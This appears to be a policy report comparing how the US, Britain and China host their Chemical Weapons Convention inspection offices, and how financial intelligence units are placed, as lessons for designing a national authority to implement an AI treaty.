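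If the plant needs a facility agreement, the inspectors and the host team draft it during the visit. The company can comment on the draft and, as far as practicable, watch the negotiations. Commerce has to approve the final text, and State makes sure the government concludes it with the OPCW. A company with an agreement can still refuse consent to the next inspection, and Commerce then has to get a warrant.

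The State Department acts mainly at the beginning, and again when there is an agreement to conclude. The Commerce Department makes nearly all the decisions on site, including some that depend on what the treaty means. If the host team's leader refuses a request for access and the OPCW complains, State has to answer for a decision that none of its officials made. The French foreign minister has the same problem with declarations.

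### What happened to the companies

In September 2000 Congress was considering the effects of similar inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Drug companies feared for their trade secrets, reputations and budgets, as chemical companies had before the United States ratified the CWC. *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000) describes how the first seven inspected companies had fared. Brock gave this testimony to a House subcommittee as a managing director at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

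The companies believed they had kept their secrets. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom that the inspectors would not enter. Another covered the labels on its pipes. A third made sure its control room screens showed nothing sensitive before the inspectors came in. Some gave the inspectors summary sheets instead of raw production data, which would have revealed too much. None of the seven reported bad publicity, whether or not they had told their neighbours about the inspection.

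The reported costs ranged from $6,000 to $107,000. One company shut down production during the visit for safety reasons and included the lost business in its costs. Two hired outside lawyers. But Brock found that Commerce had given companies no detailed guidance on what to include, so one counted the cost of briefing its executives afterwards, while others counted only the hours from Commerce's notice to the inspectors' departure. GAO did not audit the figures.

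Seven companies are a small sample, and a company may not know that it has lost a secret. Still, the testimony makes it hard to argue that inspections must ruin a firm. It is less reassuring for AI. A chemical company could cover its pipe labels because the inspectors did not need to read them. In an AI inspection, the log of a training run might be both the evidence the inspectors need and what the developer most wants to hide, so a host team would have to find a way to check the log without handing it over.

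Commerce published a longer record in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of its first five years. By February 2006 it had hosted 67 inspections and sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments. The average inspection had cost a company about $24,000, 55% less than the bureau's 1999 forecast, which must have been about $53,000. Commerce gave part of the credit to its preparation with companies, and it had made 81 advisory visits to plants. The average depends on the companies' own cost reports, which Brock had found inconsistent, so it is better evidence that costs were modest than of how far they fell below the forecast.

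The review also reports that Commerce was able to demonstrate compliance at every plant inspected. The department was assessing its own work, but the review does describe mistakes. Some companies based their declarations on sales figures instead of the amounts they had produced or used, as the rules required. This happened most often when headquarters staff, far from the plant, filled in the form. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its finance department declared the computing power it had paid for without asking the engineers how much each training run had used.

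These figures are twenty years old. If inspections had continued at the early rate of about twelve a year, there would now have been about 300. The rules in force in 2026 allow at most 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals combined. The latter were the largest group among the more than 640 sites that had to declare in 2006, so a typical site could go well over a decade without a visit.

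AI inspections would probably follow the opposite pattern, with the same officials returning to the same few companies. They would learn the technology faster than officials who see a different plant each time, but they would also have more opportunity to become too friendly with the companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *About the CWC* lists two Commerce aims that can conflict: demonstrating American compliance, and protecting confidential information as far as possible while keeping costs to companies low. Companies have good reason to trust a department with those aims, but a foreign government might want to know how often the department had sided with the inspectors.

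### How much trouble did the split cause?

The host teams typically had six to eight members from Commerce and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, plus an FBI agent whom the 1998 Act required. According to Brock, the agent was there to guard against spying. A company worried about its secrets therefore had to admit up to nine officials from its own government along with the foreign inspectors.

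The Pentagon staff were there because Commerce was new to escorting inspectors. The division between State and Commerce was not the reason, since State was not a regular member of the teams. By 2006 Commerce had learned enough from the Pentagon staff to plan to do the escorting itself by the end of the year, which it expected to shrink the teams by one or two people. An AI regulator would probably need to borrow escorts at first too. It might have to choose them carefully, since Anthropic, for one, has been in court with the Pentagon.

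Disputes over access were a more serious problem. In the first eighteen months, American officials and OPCW inspectors disagreed several times about how much of a site the convention entitled the inspectors to see. This was partly because it was unclear where a "plant" ended and the rest of the "plant site" began, as Commerce's definitions used undefined terms such as "operational control". Commerce wrote guidance on drawing these boundaries and added a tour of the whole site to the procedure. The inspectors became better at explaining why they wanted to see something. By 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security considered the differences resolved.

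Any new office might have had these arguments, so they are weak evidence against the split, but they do show what expertise a host team needs. The American team had to know both how a chemical plant is laid out and what the convention required, and Commerce was stronger on plant layout. Under an AI treaty, the host team and the inspectors would also have to agree on boundaries, such as whether the treaty covers a whole data centre or only the machines a developer rents there.

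The clearest drawback of dividing the work is in the export rules. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign inspector can count as an export, and two departments control exports. Commerce's regulations make an exception for OPCW inspectors, but State's, which cover military technology, do not, so a company needs the government's express approval before it can show inspectors data that State controls. The company is also supposed to tell the host team which of its data fall under State's rules, if it knows.

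The boundary between the two sets of rules has also moved. In 2002 the government transferred three Schedule 1 and three Schedule 2 chemicals from Commerce's export list to State's, and one Schedule 3 chemical the other way. An inspector could therefore ask much the same question about two chemicals and get an immediate answer about only one. Commerce's remedy was to bring in, when necessary, officials who could approve disclosures. That is sensible, but it enlarges a host team that Commerce was trying to shrink.

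An AI treaty might give an inspector the right to examine a model that export law forbids the company to show. The treaty's implementing Act could prevent this conflict with an exception for inspectors that covers every department's export controls. That would be simpler than relying on a single host, which would remove the problem only if it also took over both sets of export rules.

In practice, State and Commerce did not keep strictly to their roles. Commerce also worked with foreign governments, which evidently found its inspection experience useful. With Romania, it worked on a programme to help other countries carry out the convention, and by February 2006 the programme had reached more than 113 members. Commerce also led American work on a proposal to deal with late declarations from other countries.

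### Late law, or the wrong host?

The United States was very late in opening its chemical industry to inspection. The convention took effect in April 1997 and required members to submit their first declarations within 30 days of joining, according to GAO's *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation* (2004). The first American industry declarations reached the OPCW in March 2000, and the first industry inspection followed in May.

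| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the implementing Act | April 1997 to October 1998 | 18 months |
| The president divides the work among departments | October 1998 to June 1999 | 8 months |
| Commerce issues rules and companies send declarations | June 1999 to March 2000 | 9 months |

The choice of host cannot explain the first 18 months. Until Congress passed the Act, no department had its powers to make companies report or admit inspectors, so a single agency would have had to wait just as long. Australia avoided this delay by passing its own Act before it ratified the convention.

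The split may have lengthened the other 17 months. If Congress had given one department all the powers, the president would have had less to divide, and that department would not have needed State's approval for its rules. But someone would still have had to write the rules, and companies would still have needed time to find their records and fill in the forms. The departments probably spent only a small part of this time waiting for each other, though the dates alone do not show how much.

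The experience of other countries also points to legislation as the main obstacle. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported OPCW figures showing that 86% of members had set up a National Authority by early 2006, but only 35% had adopted all the necessary laws. Evidently, it is much easier to choose an office than to give it powers. A government preparing for an AI treaty could spend a year deciding which ministry should host the authority and still have no legal power to make a developer admit inspectors.

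### An AI regulator in the Commerce Department

Three proposals in Congress would give Commerce much of the authority it lacked for chemicals in 1997. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their shared structure, in which a new regulator in Commerce would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and one was still a discussion draft.

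| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous one |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised version, Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

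If any of these passed, Commerce would be the obvious department to deal with developers under a treaty, because it would already know the companies and have legal powers over them. State could then be the National Authority and speak to the inspectorate, as it does for chemicals. Congress would still have to pass a law to implement the treaty, with rules on admitting foreign inspectors, obtaining warrants and protecting what the inspectors learned.

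The SAFE AI Act would give Commerce the most expertise, because its officials would already have tested models inside the companies. Under the other two bills, the independent organisations would have much of that knowledge, so Commerce would have to hire technical staff or bring the outside testers onto its host teams.

Approving AI models could also compromise Commerce's work as the treaty office. If Commerce had allowed a model's release and the inspectorate later questioned it, Commerce would be defending its own decision as well as the company's conduct. Chemical inspections raise this problem less often, because Commerce mostly checks what a plant has reported and does not certify its products as safe. State would be in a better position to admit a mistake, provided it had a few people who could understand the technical evidence without Commerce's help.

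The regulator's rank would also matter. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* examines an earlier version of that bill, in which the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge of frontier AI, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The analysis attributes the difference to the way the drafters reused an older bill, and they may have changed the provision since. If they kept it, the official who answered for American developers would depend on a single cabinet member for the job.

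Commerce has already had to regulate frontier AI with powers designed for other purposes. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable because of a vulnerability. In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research organisation, takes no side on whether the decision was wise but criticises its legal basis as ad hoc and potentially questionable, and objects that Anthropic had no due process. A developer that had been through this might be wary of volunteering information to Commerce unless a new law set out what the department could do with it.

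The Energy Department is another candidate. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put a mandatory testing programme there, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Energy runs the national laboratories and already handles inspections at its own sites under the CWC, so it would bring scientists and some experience of hosting inspectors. But it has not collected chemical declarations from private companies or taken inspectors into their plants, as Commerce has.

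Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but that most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If a treaty took effect during that time, the United States could owe an inspectorate declarations it had no power to collect, as it did in 1997.

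## Britain and China: an office in the ministry that deals with industry

In the United States, companies deal with the Commerce Department, but the State Department is the National Authority. Britain and China run the daily work of the CWC from ministries concerned with the economy, the energy department in Britain and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in China. Such a ministry should know the firms it has to check, but it may also have the job of helping them grow. British MPs were worried about this conflict in 1995, before Britain's office existed.

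### What the British office does

Britain's National Authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Companies and universities enter their figures in a secure online database, and the office compiles the national declaration and sends it to the OPCW.

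In 2025, 66 organisations declared plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, nine declared work with Schedule 2 chemicals, one with Schedule 1 and none with Schedule 3. Another 253 handled or traded amounts too small for a full declaration, and the office added their figures to the national totals. Britain sets no minimum for these smaller reports, so the office knows about firms that handle or trade far less than the amount at which the OPCW would inspect them.

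Britain received five OPCW inspections in 2025 and has had more than 200 since 1997. Three of the five were at plants making unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples for analysis at one of them. The other two were at Porton Down, the defence ministry's laboratory for chemical and biological protection, where the government keeps its one Schedule 1 facility and destroys old munitions. The *CWC inspection guide*, a British handbook for inspected sites, explains that someone from the site and someone from the National Authority accompany the inspectors whenever they leave their room.

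The office also issues licences to make, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025, eleven organisations held individual licences for medical, pharmaceutical or research work, and two of them could produce the chemicals. The licences help Britain stay under the convention's national limit of one tonne.

Britain's foreign and defence ministries keep some of the work. In an action plan from around the early 2010s, the UK government said the Foreign Office chaired regular meetings on CWC policy with the defence ministry, the energy ministry and the defence laboratory at Porton Down, which supplies scientific advice. But the National Authority handles inspections at defence sites as well as industrial ones, whereas in the United States the Pentagon is responsible for inspections at its own sites.

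The office also does some of the diplomacy, under a policy that the Foreign Office coordinates. *The Chemical Weapons Convention UK National Authority*, written by the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), then the energy ministry, reports that the office regularly represented Britain at the OPCW's Executive Council and annual conference. The ministry also paid Britain's OPCW subscription. Officials who had compiled the figures could therefore answer questions about them in The Hague. Australia gets the same advantage by putting its regulator inside the foreign ministry.

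### Five hosts since 1997

In July 1994 a minister told Parliament that the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) would host the authority, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1994 vol 246 c391W* (1994). The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 did not fix this choice. It gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", a phrase that in British law covers any senior minister with that title, so a prime minister can move the office without asking Parliament for a new Act. The office has had five hosts:

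| Host | Years | What ended the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Trade and Industry | To 2007 | A new business department replaced it |
| Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform | 2007–08 | Energy policy went to a new department |
| Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) | 2008–16 | It merged with the business department |
| Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | 2016–23 | The government split it up |
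| Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Since 2023 | |

These changes had little to do with chemicals. The office moved when prime ministers moved energy policy. It was evidently part of the energy side of the DTI before there was a separate energy department, since the energy minister wrote the foreword to the UK government's *Annual Report 2006 Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007).

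The moves do not seem to have harmed the main work. Britain must declare each year's activity within 90 days of the end of that year. It sent its declarations on 24 March 2006, 19 March 2009 and 18 March 2025, under three different hosts. The office's workload has shrunk, mostly because the industry has. In 1997, 132 organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals, twice as many as in 2025.

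There are signs of smaller problems, such as late reporting. The report on 2021 reached Parliament in July 2022, but the report on 2022, the first under the present department, did not appear until 28 November 2023, according to the government's *Annual Report for 2022 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2023). The reorganisation is a plausible reason for the delay, though the government did not explain it. By July 2026 the report was again being published in summer.

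The moves also separated the office from export licensing, which had been alongside it in the DTI in 2006. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Annual Report for 2009 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2010) refers exporters to the business department. A unit in the Department for Business and Trade now handles export licences, but the National Authority still reviews applications involving certain chemicals, so two departments have to agree on work that one used to do.

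It is harder to tell whether the office lost staff when it moved. MPs heard in 1995 that it would have seven people, but the annual reports for 2006, 2009 and 2025 give no staff numbers. A team that small can probably move between ministries without losing much, provided its members and its database move together. Moving might be harder for an AI office that borrowed its engineers from elsewhere in the host ministry, because a reorganisation could leave them behind.

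### China's office and its local branches

China has far more plants to manage. Its declaration for 2022 covered 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for the OPCW to inspect, according to *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation of the Chemical* (2023) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Those 1,390 sites were about 28% of the world's total.

In China, seventeen government bodies meet to coordinate implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They study problems, propose changes to the law, coordinate the reception of inspectors and oversee how the country manages controlled chemicals. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) does the daily organising. Provinces have their own implementation bodies, as do cities and counties in areas with a large chemical industry. Officials in this system issue permits to build plants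 for controlled chemicals and to make, import or export the chemicals. Through the building permits, the government learns of a plant before it produces anything.

The worry about conflicting aims depends partly on where the office sits inside MIIT. A Chinese implementation report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, identifies the office as the ministry's Department of Production Safety. A safety department presumably has less reason than an industrial policy department to care how much a plant produces. In Xinjiang, though, the regional implementation office appears to be part of the body that manages the petrochemical industry.

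*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) reports that China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. No other member has received as many. Most of the remaining inspections concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. The foreign ministry runs a separate office for those weapons because destroying them depends on negotiations with Japan.

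The foreign ministry also speaks for China at the OPCW. In March 2026 Ambassador Shen Bo set out the country's position to the Executive Council (Shen, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). MIIT has direct contact with the OPCW too. Diplomat Magazine's *Deputy Minister Liu, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology of China* (2017) reports that an MIIT deputy minister met the OPCW's head in The Hague to discuss cooperation.

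It is not entirely clear which ministry is formally the National Authority. The foreign ministry's account, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), describes the joint meeting and the MIIT office under the heading "National Authority". But the OPCW's page on China, *la República Popular China*, lists the authority at Chaoyangmen Nandajie 2 in Beijing, which is the foreign ministry's address. This may be only a mailing address. If it is more than that, China's arrangement is closer to the American split than it first appears, with diplomats handling relations with the OPCW and an economic ministry dealing with the plants.

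### Does an economic ministry know the firms?

The case for an economic ministry is that it already knows the companies, collects their data and employs people who understand the business. Companies may also cooperate with it more readily. The DTI consulted industry for most of 1995 and simplified the declaration forms. It expected this to reduce compliance costs, estimated at up to £8 million.

But the DTI knew less about the industry than this argument assumes. When the bill reached the Commons, the minister, Phillip Oppenheim, admitted that no single list existed of the firms that might make or use the listed chemicals, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 23 November 1995 vol 267 cc810-48* (1995). The industry was too large and scattered for one. The bill therefore let the minister require firms to identify themselves. It included criminal penalties for firms that did not, because other countries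 had found that few replied without them.

It also had to get much of its expertise from outside. Lord Peston, who led for the opposition in the Lords, argued that the department could not operate the law without expert advice (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 February 1996 vol 569 cc1428-48*). The government did not really dispute this, and its minister expected the office to rely heavily on Porton Down to keep up with new chemicals that could become weapons. A department that handles trade policy may employ economists and lawyers who know an industry's markets but could not tell whether a plant's figures make chemical sense.

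China offers better evidence for the argument. Many companies there struggled to tell which of their products counted as declarable organic chemicals, so in 2018 China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 such chemicals, with their formulas, uses and code numbers. The authority checked it with the OPCW's staff and published it in 2019, as the People's Republic of China (2023) explains in a position paper on industry verification. This work takes chemistry and a close knowledge of how companies fill in forms.

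For AI, a technology ministry would have an easier start than the DTI, because there are few frontier developers and it would almost certainly know them already. It might be less familiar with companies that rent out computing power. Its officials might also know more about the developers' investment plans than about their training methods, and would then depend on a technical body, as the DTI depended on Porton Down.

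### The quarrel over promoting and policing

The DTI also helped British companies sell abroad. Adam Ingram, speaking for Labour in 1995, asked MPs to imagine a manufacturer with a large foreign order for chemicals that could be used in weapons, though nobody could prove they would be. He argued that the DTI would be under strong pressure not to look closely at the customer. The example was persuasive because a public inquiry under Sir Richard Scott was then examining British exports to Iraq. The Foreign Office had wanted to keep an embargo on machine tools that could make arms, while the DTI had feared that this would hurt trade.

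Nick Harvey, a Liberal Democrat, warned of "too cosy a relationship" between the department and the industry. Michael Jopling, a member of the governing Conservative party and a director of a chemical company, shared this worry and would have preferred the Foreign Office to sponsor the bill.

The critics' best evidence was that the bill came late. Britain signed the convention in January 1993, but the government did not publish a draft law until July 1995. Ingram blamed the DTI, and in particular Michael Heseltine's dislike of regulation when he ran it. Jopling also blamed the department, though not Heseltine by name. Oppenheim replied that the convention was complicated and that the DTI had to consult widely. He added that the department had "the conflicting duty of trying to minimise the burdens on business".

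That nearly conceded the point. Still, Britain passed its Act before the convention took effect in 1997, while the United States, under a different arrangement, did not have its law in time. If the DTI did delay, it did so while deciding what the law should say and when to introduce it. A government choosing a ministry to host its AI treaty authority should therefore consider who will draft the implementing law as well as who will enforce it.

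There is less evidence of weak enforcement once the office was running. In 2006 OPCW inspectors visited a British Schedule 2 site that did not have enough records to account for all the chemicals it had made. Nobody suspected that they had gone into weapons. The office reminded companies of their responsibilities and did not name the site in its report to Parliament. This was a gentle response, but Australia's office, inside a foreign ministry, did not name its late-reporting plant in Melbourne either. The British reports for 2006, 2009 and 2025 mention no prosecutions, which could mean that firms obeyed the law or that the office was reluctant to prosecute them.

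The Chinese record has a more serious case. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes in its *China Chemical Overview* an allegation about a spill of nitrogen mustard at a pharmaceutical factory. Nitrogen mustard is a blistering agent on Schedule 1, the convention's strictest list, so China should have declared it even if it existed only briefly while the factory was making something else. If the allegation is right, the system missed it. But an honest office with 1,450 sites to manage could have missed it too, particularly if the factory did not realise that it had to declare a passing step in its process.

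Parts of China's 2023 position paper on industry verification read like a request from the industry. In it, China asks the OPCW to avoid extra burdens on companies and to leave less room for "arbitrary discretion" when it judges inspections. China also proposes fewer repeat visits to plants handling one group of Schedule 2 chemicals used in flame retardants. These plants make up 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. In 2025 China still had concerns about the number of industrial inspections in the OPCW's next budget but did not block the budget, according to its delegation's statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*.

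MIIT's influence does not explain all of this. The country that receives the most inspections has a reason to want fewer, whichever ministry hosts its office, and diplomats presented these positions. Some of the proposals, such as clearer rules for calculating a plant's capacity, would also make declarations more accurate.

In the chemical cases, therefore, the conflict affected the timing of a law and perhaps a state's bargaining position. The cases contain no evidence that an economic ministry knowingly protected a company that broke the convention, but this is only weakly reassuring, because a ministry that did so would have tried to keep it secret.

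### Separate units, public reports and outside inspectors

Ingram proposed a stand-alone agency that would report to Parliament through the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI). He wanted it to have its own management and reports, but not complete independence. Oppenheim refused because of the national security implications, and argued that a department answerable to Parliament offered the best guarantee. Neither security nor accountability strictly required him to refuse, since Australia's regulator handles secrets inside a department while its director has his own powers.

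MPs won a legal duty to publish an annual report. Hansard's *HC Deb 06 December 1995 vol 268 cc433-43* (1995) records Ingram's belief that the amendment creating this duty was only the second from the opposition that a government had accepted in 25 years. The report has survived every change of host, which an informal promise by one minister might not have done. It shows how many inspections took place and whether Britain met its deadlines, but not how many firms declared late or what happened to them, so it is less useful for judging how strict the office is.

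The government refused to write an advisory committee into the law but set one up in 1997 anyway. The committee was a poor safeguard against the office becoming too close to the industry. All seven members came from the chemical industry or universities, and the chairman was the managing director of a chemical company, according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Reappointment to the Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority Advisory Committee* (2009). Members with these backgrounds can explain how a rule will work in a factory, but they are not well placed to complain that the office is too lenient with the industry. Ministers could also abolish the committee easily because it had no basis in law. They announced its abolition in the UK government's *Public Bodies Reform* (2010), a list of bodies to close or change, although the department later had another committee with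 a similar purpose.

OPCW inspectors are a better check because their careers do not depend on the host ministry. They found the missing records in 2006. But they can visit only a small share of the plants in a big industry. China received about 33 industrial inspections between April 2023 and the end of 2024. At that rate, roughly 20 a year, inspectors would need about 70 years to visit each of its 1,390 inspectable sites once. In most years, only Chinese government officials could notice a false declaration by most plants.

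### A ministry with national AI companies to promote

International inspectors could be a much stronger check on AI because they could return to the same few companies every year, which would make it harder for a lenient ministry to hide a problem.

In other ways the conflict would probably be worse. A chemicals ministry deals with hundreds of firms, and closing one plant rarely matters to the whole economy. A technology ministry might have only one or two frontier developers to promote. It might have subsidised their data centres, bought their services for the government and told voters that the country's future depended on them. Penalising one would then damage the ministry's policy.

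Chemical companies also had reasons to want the CWC. Few of them wanted to make weapons, and the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined. The Chemical Industries Association warned in 1995 that British exporters would suffer if Britain joined late. By contrast, an AI treaty that capped the computing power used in training would limit the developers' main product. The British and Chinese offices have mostly had to persuade companies to fill in forms correctly, so their record does not show how an economic ministry would behave when a treaty threatened its most valuable firms.

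Published reports would also work less well. The government told the Lords in 1996 that even a national total could reveal a company's secrets if only one or two companies made the chemical. This would be normal in frontier AI, where one developer might account for almost all of a country's training compute. An AI office could instead publish how many declarations were late, how often companies had refused access and what penalties followed. It could also give the underlying figures to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Ingram wanted a committee to see Britain's report to the OPCW after officials had removed the commercially sensitive parts, but the same cuts might leave little in an AI report.

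An economic ministry could still be a reasonable host if the law kept the treaty office separate from the officials who promote AI. The director would need the power to penalise a developer without the minister's approval, as would the director of an office modelled on Australia's. Someone outside the ministry should also have a large part in drafting the law, because the DTI's critics thought the department did the most harm before the British office opened.

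## Financial intelligence units and health focal points: what wider surveys show about hosts

The chemical weapons offices in Australia, the United States, Britain and China have different hosts, but the countries also differ in size, law and industry, so comparing them cannot isolate the host's effect. Other international regimes have required nearly every government to choose a host for a financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and for a national focal point, which warns the World Health Organization (WHO) of disease outbreaks. Researchers have surveyed the results in both cases.

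Governments have put their financial intelligence units in finance ministries, police forces and prosecutors' offices, which allows some comparison between hosts. Most health focal points are in health ministries, so they allow very little comparison, but the officials who run them have described what it is like to report to an international body from inside one ministry.

### Four types of financial intelligence unit

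When a bank suspects that a customer is laundering money, it reports the transaction to its country's financial intelligence unit. The unit checks the report against other data and, if the suspicion holds up, passes the case to the police or prosecutors. It also exchanges information with units abroad.

No accepted model existed when the first financial intelligence units opened in the early 1990s, so countries put them in different places. The IMF and World Bank's *Financial Intelligence Units* (2004), a handbook for governments setting one up, sorts them into four types. The numbers below come from the *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026) of the Egmont Group, the units' international association. Of its 182 members, 139 answered its survey.

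| Type | Usual host | Units in 2025 | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Finance ministry, central bank or financial regulator | 102 | Banks are more willing to report | Fewer legal powers, slower action, often under ministers' direct supervision |
| Police | Police force or criminal intelligence service | 18 | Fast action, easy access to criminal intelligence | Banks may hold back mere suspicions, and police may lack financial expertise |
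| Judicial | Prosecutor's office | 2 | More independence from politicians, immediate use of judicial powers | Most of the police type's weaknesses, and trouble exchanging information with other types |
| Hybrid | A combination of these | 17 | Meant to combine the others' strengths | Too varied to generalise |

The boundaries between the types are loose. The IMF and World Bank call their own classification somewhat arbitrary, and they list Jersey and Guernsey as both police and hybrid. Some administrative units also employ police officers who keep their powers. As with the National Authorities for chemical weapons, the host's name may not show who does the work.

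### Whether banks will report

The main argument for an administrative unit is that it acts as a "buffer" between banks and the police. A bank rarely has hard evidence that a customer is a criminal, and it may fear that a mistaken suspicion will turn into an accusation. Some of its clients would also dislike it having a direct link to the police. An administrative unit can check the suspicion first and pass on only the cases that still look suspicious. If the report goes straight to the police, they may be able to use it to investigate any crime, which gives the bank another reason not to report.

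But the IMF and World Bank also describe countries where strict banking secrecy makes a prosecutor the better recipient, because banks will cooperate only if they have a direct link to the judicial authorities. In many countries, the judiciary's independence also reassures the financial industry. Trust evidently depends on an institution's reputation in its own country. The handbook advises governments to assess possible hosts before choosing, and warns against a host that the firms under its authority do not trust.

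The buffer's drawback is that it separates the people who analyse the reports from the people who investigate crimes, as Stroligo, Hsu and Kouts (2018) point out in *Financial Intelligence Units Working With Law Enforcement Authorities and Prosecutors*. The same separation could arise under an AI treaty if a technical institute checked the declarations and a different agency had the power to penalise developers. The institute might find a discrepancy that the enforcement agency did not understand or had no time to pursue.

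It is hard to test whether banks really report more to administrative units. In 2003 Slovenia's administrative unit received 79 reports of suspicious transactions, while Britain's police-type unit received about 100,000. Britain had about 30 times as many people but more than 1,200 times as many reports. The gap is more likely to come from different rules on what to report and different penalties for failing to do so than from banks preferring the police. A heavy fine for missing a criminal's payment gives a bank a reason to report harmless payments too.

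In *Effectiveness of EU anti-money laundering policy*, Ferwerda criticises the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards on money laundering, for using such counts to judge countries' performance. The buffer argument is plausible, and most countries have chosen a host that fits it, but the evidence for it is mainly officials' experience of dealing with banks.

### The power to act

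Speed is the main argument for a police unit. Money can leave the country while an analyst in a finance ministry is still trying to persuade the police to act. A police unit can normally use its host's powers to freeze transactions and seize assets without a special law.

However, a government can give an administrative unit some of these powers. Slovenia's unit was an office of the finance ministry with about 17 staff, and it could stop a transaction for up to 72 hours. In the Egmont Group survey, 97 of the 139 units could postpone or suspend transactions. Only 37 of the 139 were not administrative, so at least 60 administrative units had this power. By the same calculation, at least 21 administrative units could freeze funds or other assets.

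These figures are good evidence that an authority's legal powers do not have to come from its host ministry. An AI authority in a digital or foreign ministry could have a similar temporary power. If the inspectorate questioned a declaration, for example, the authority could order a developer to preserve its training logs or to pause a training run for a few days. The survey does not show how often the financial units use their powers, or whether finance ministry officials hesitate longer than police officers to use them.

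### Do some types get better results?

The Financial Action Task Force still lets each country choose its type of financial intelligence unit, so researchers have plenty of variation to study. *Designing the Anti-Money Laundering Supervisor* (Bartolozzi, Gara and colleagues, 2019) compares 71 national units, of which 48 were administrative and 17 were police units. It scores each unit from 0 to 1 on 26 indicators, grouped into financial powers, law enforcement features, independence and accountability.

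Administrative units averaged 0.50 for independence and 0.68 for accountability, while police units averaged 0.36 and 0.52. Police units still scored lower on both after the researchers allowed for differences in wealth, population, banking and the quality of government.

These scores describe how a government has set up its unit, such as whether the unit has its own budget and who appoints its head. They do not measure whether the unit helps to catch money launderers, which Bartolozzi and colleagues leave to other studies. The comparison is also slightly circular, because one indicator of independence is the part of government the unit belongs to. The data come mainly from evaluations carried out between 2005 and 2011. Some of the researchers worked at Italy's unit, which is administrative.

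By contrast, Jayasekara (2021), in *Administrative model of financial intelligence units*, found that countries with administrative units had less effective systems against money laundering overall, and that countries whose units had more staff did better. Jayasekara concluded that governments should reconsider the administrative model and choose one with more power. Jayasekara had planned to use a questionnaire, but too few units replied, so the study relied on public data and an effectiveness index from Jayasekara's earlier work.

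Both results could be right, since an independent unit can also be a weak one. But they are associations, and the second may have another explanation. In Bartolozzi and colleagues' sample, countries with police units were on average smaller, better governed and less corrupt by reputation, and their typical income per head was about three times as high. Such countries would probably convict more money launderers wherever they put the unit.

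The choice of host can also be a response to a country's problems. A government that does not trust its police has a good reason to put the unit elsewhere, but the unit will still depend on those police to investigate its cases. Its results may then be poor, and the administrative model will get the blame. Countries that had moved their unit from one kind of host to another, with comparable evaluations before and after, would provide more convincing evidence.

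Evaluators have mostly explained success and failure by factors other than the unit's host. The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) reviews evaluations of 23 jurisdictions, most of them in Europe. Jurisdictions with higher ratings tended to have better computer systems, wider access to data and police who regularly used the unit's reports. Those with lower ratings often had too few resources and received poor reports, especially from businesses outside finance. A government could fix most of these problems without moving the unit. However, the same evaluators gave the ratings and wrote the explanations, so the two are not independent.

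The Egmont Group, the association of financial intelligence units, accepts all four types of unit as members and has concentrated on their independence. It revised its charter to make 18 requirements on independence and autonomy binding, and gave existing members until 30 November 2028 to comply (Egmont Group, 2025). An AI treaty could phase in minimum standards for its National Authorities in the same way.

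### What the health focal points reported

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require a country to tell WHO about any event that may be an international health emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it. Each of the 196 parties must have a national focal point to send these notices and collect information from other parts of government. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012) reports that all but one party had set up a focal point by 2012.

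Like a National Authority under the CWC, a health focal point may have to tell an international body things its own government would rather keep quiet. Its experience is therefore relevant to diplomatic accountability, which the studies of financial intelligence units barely cover.

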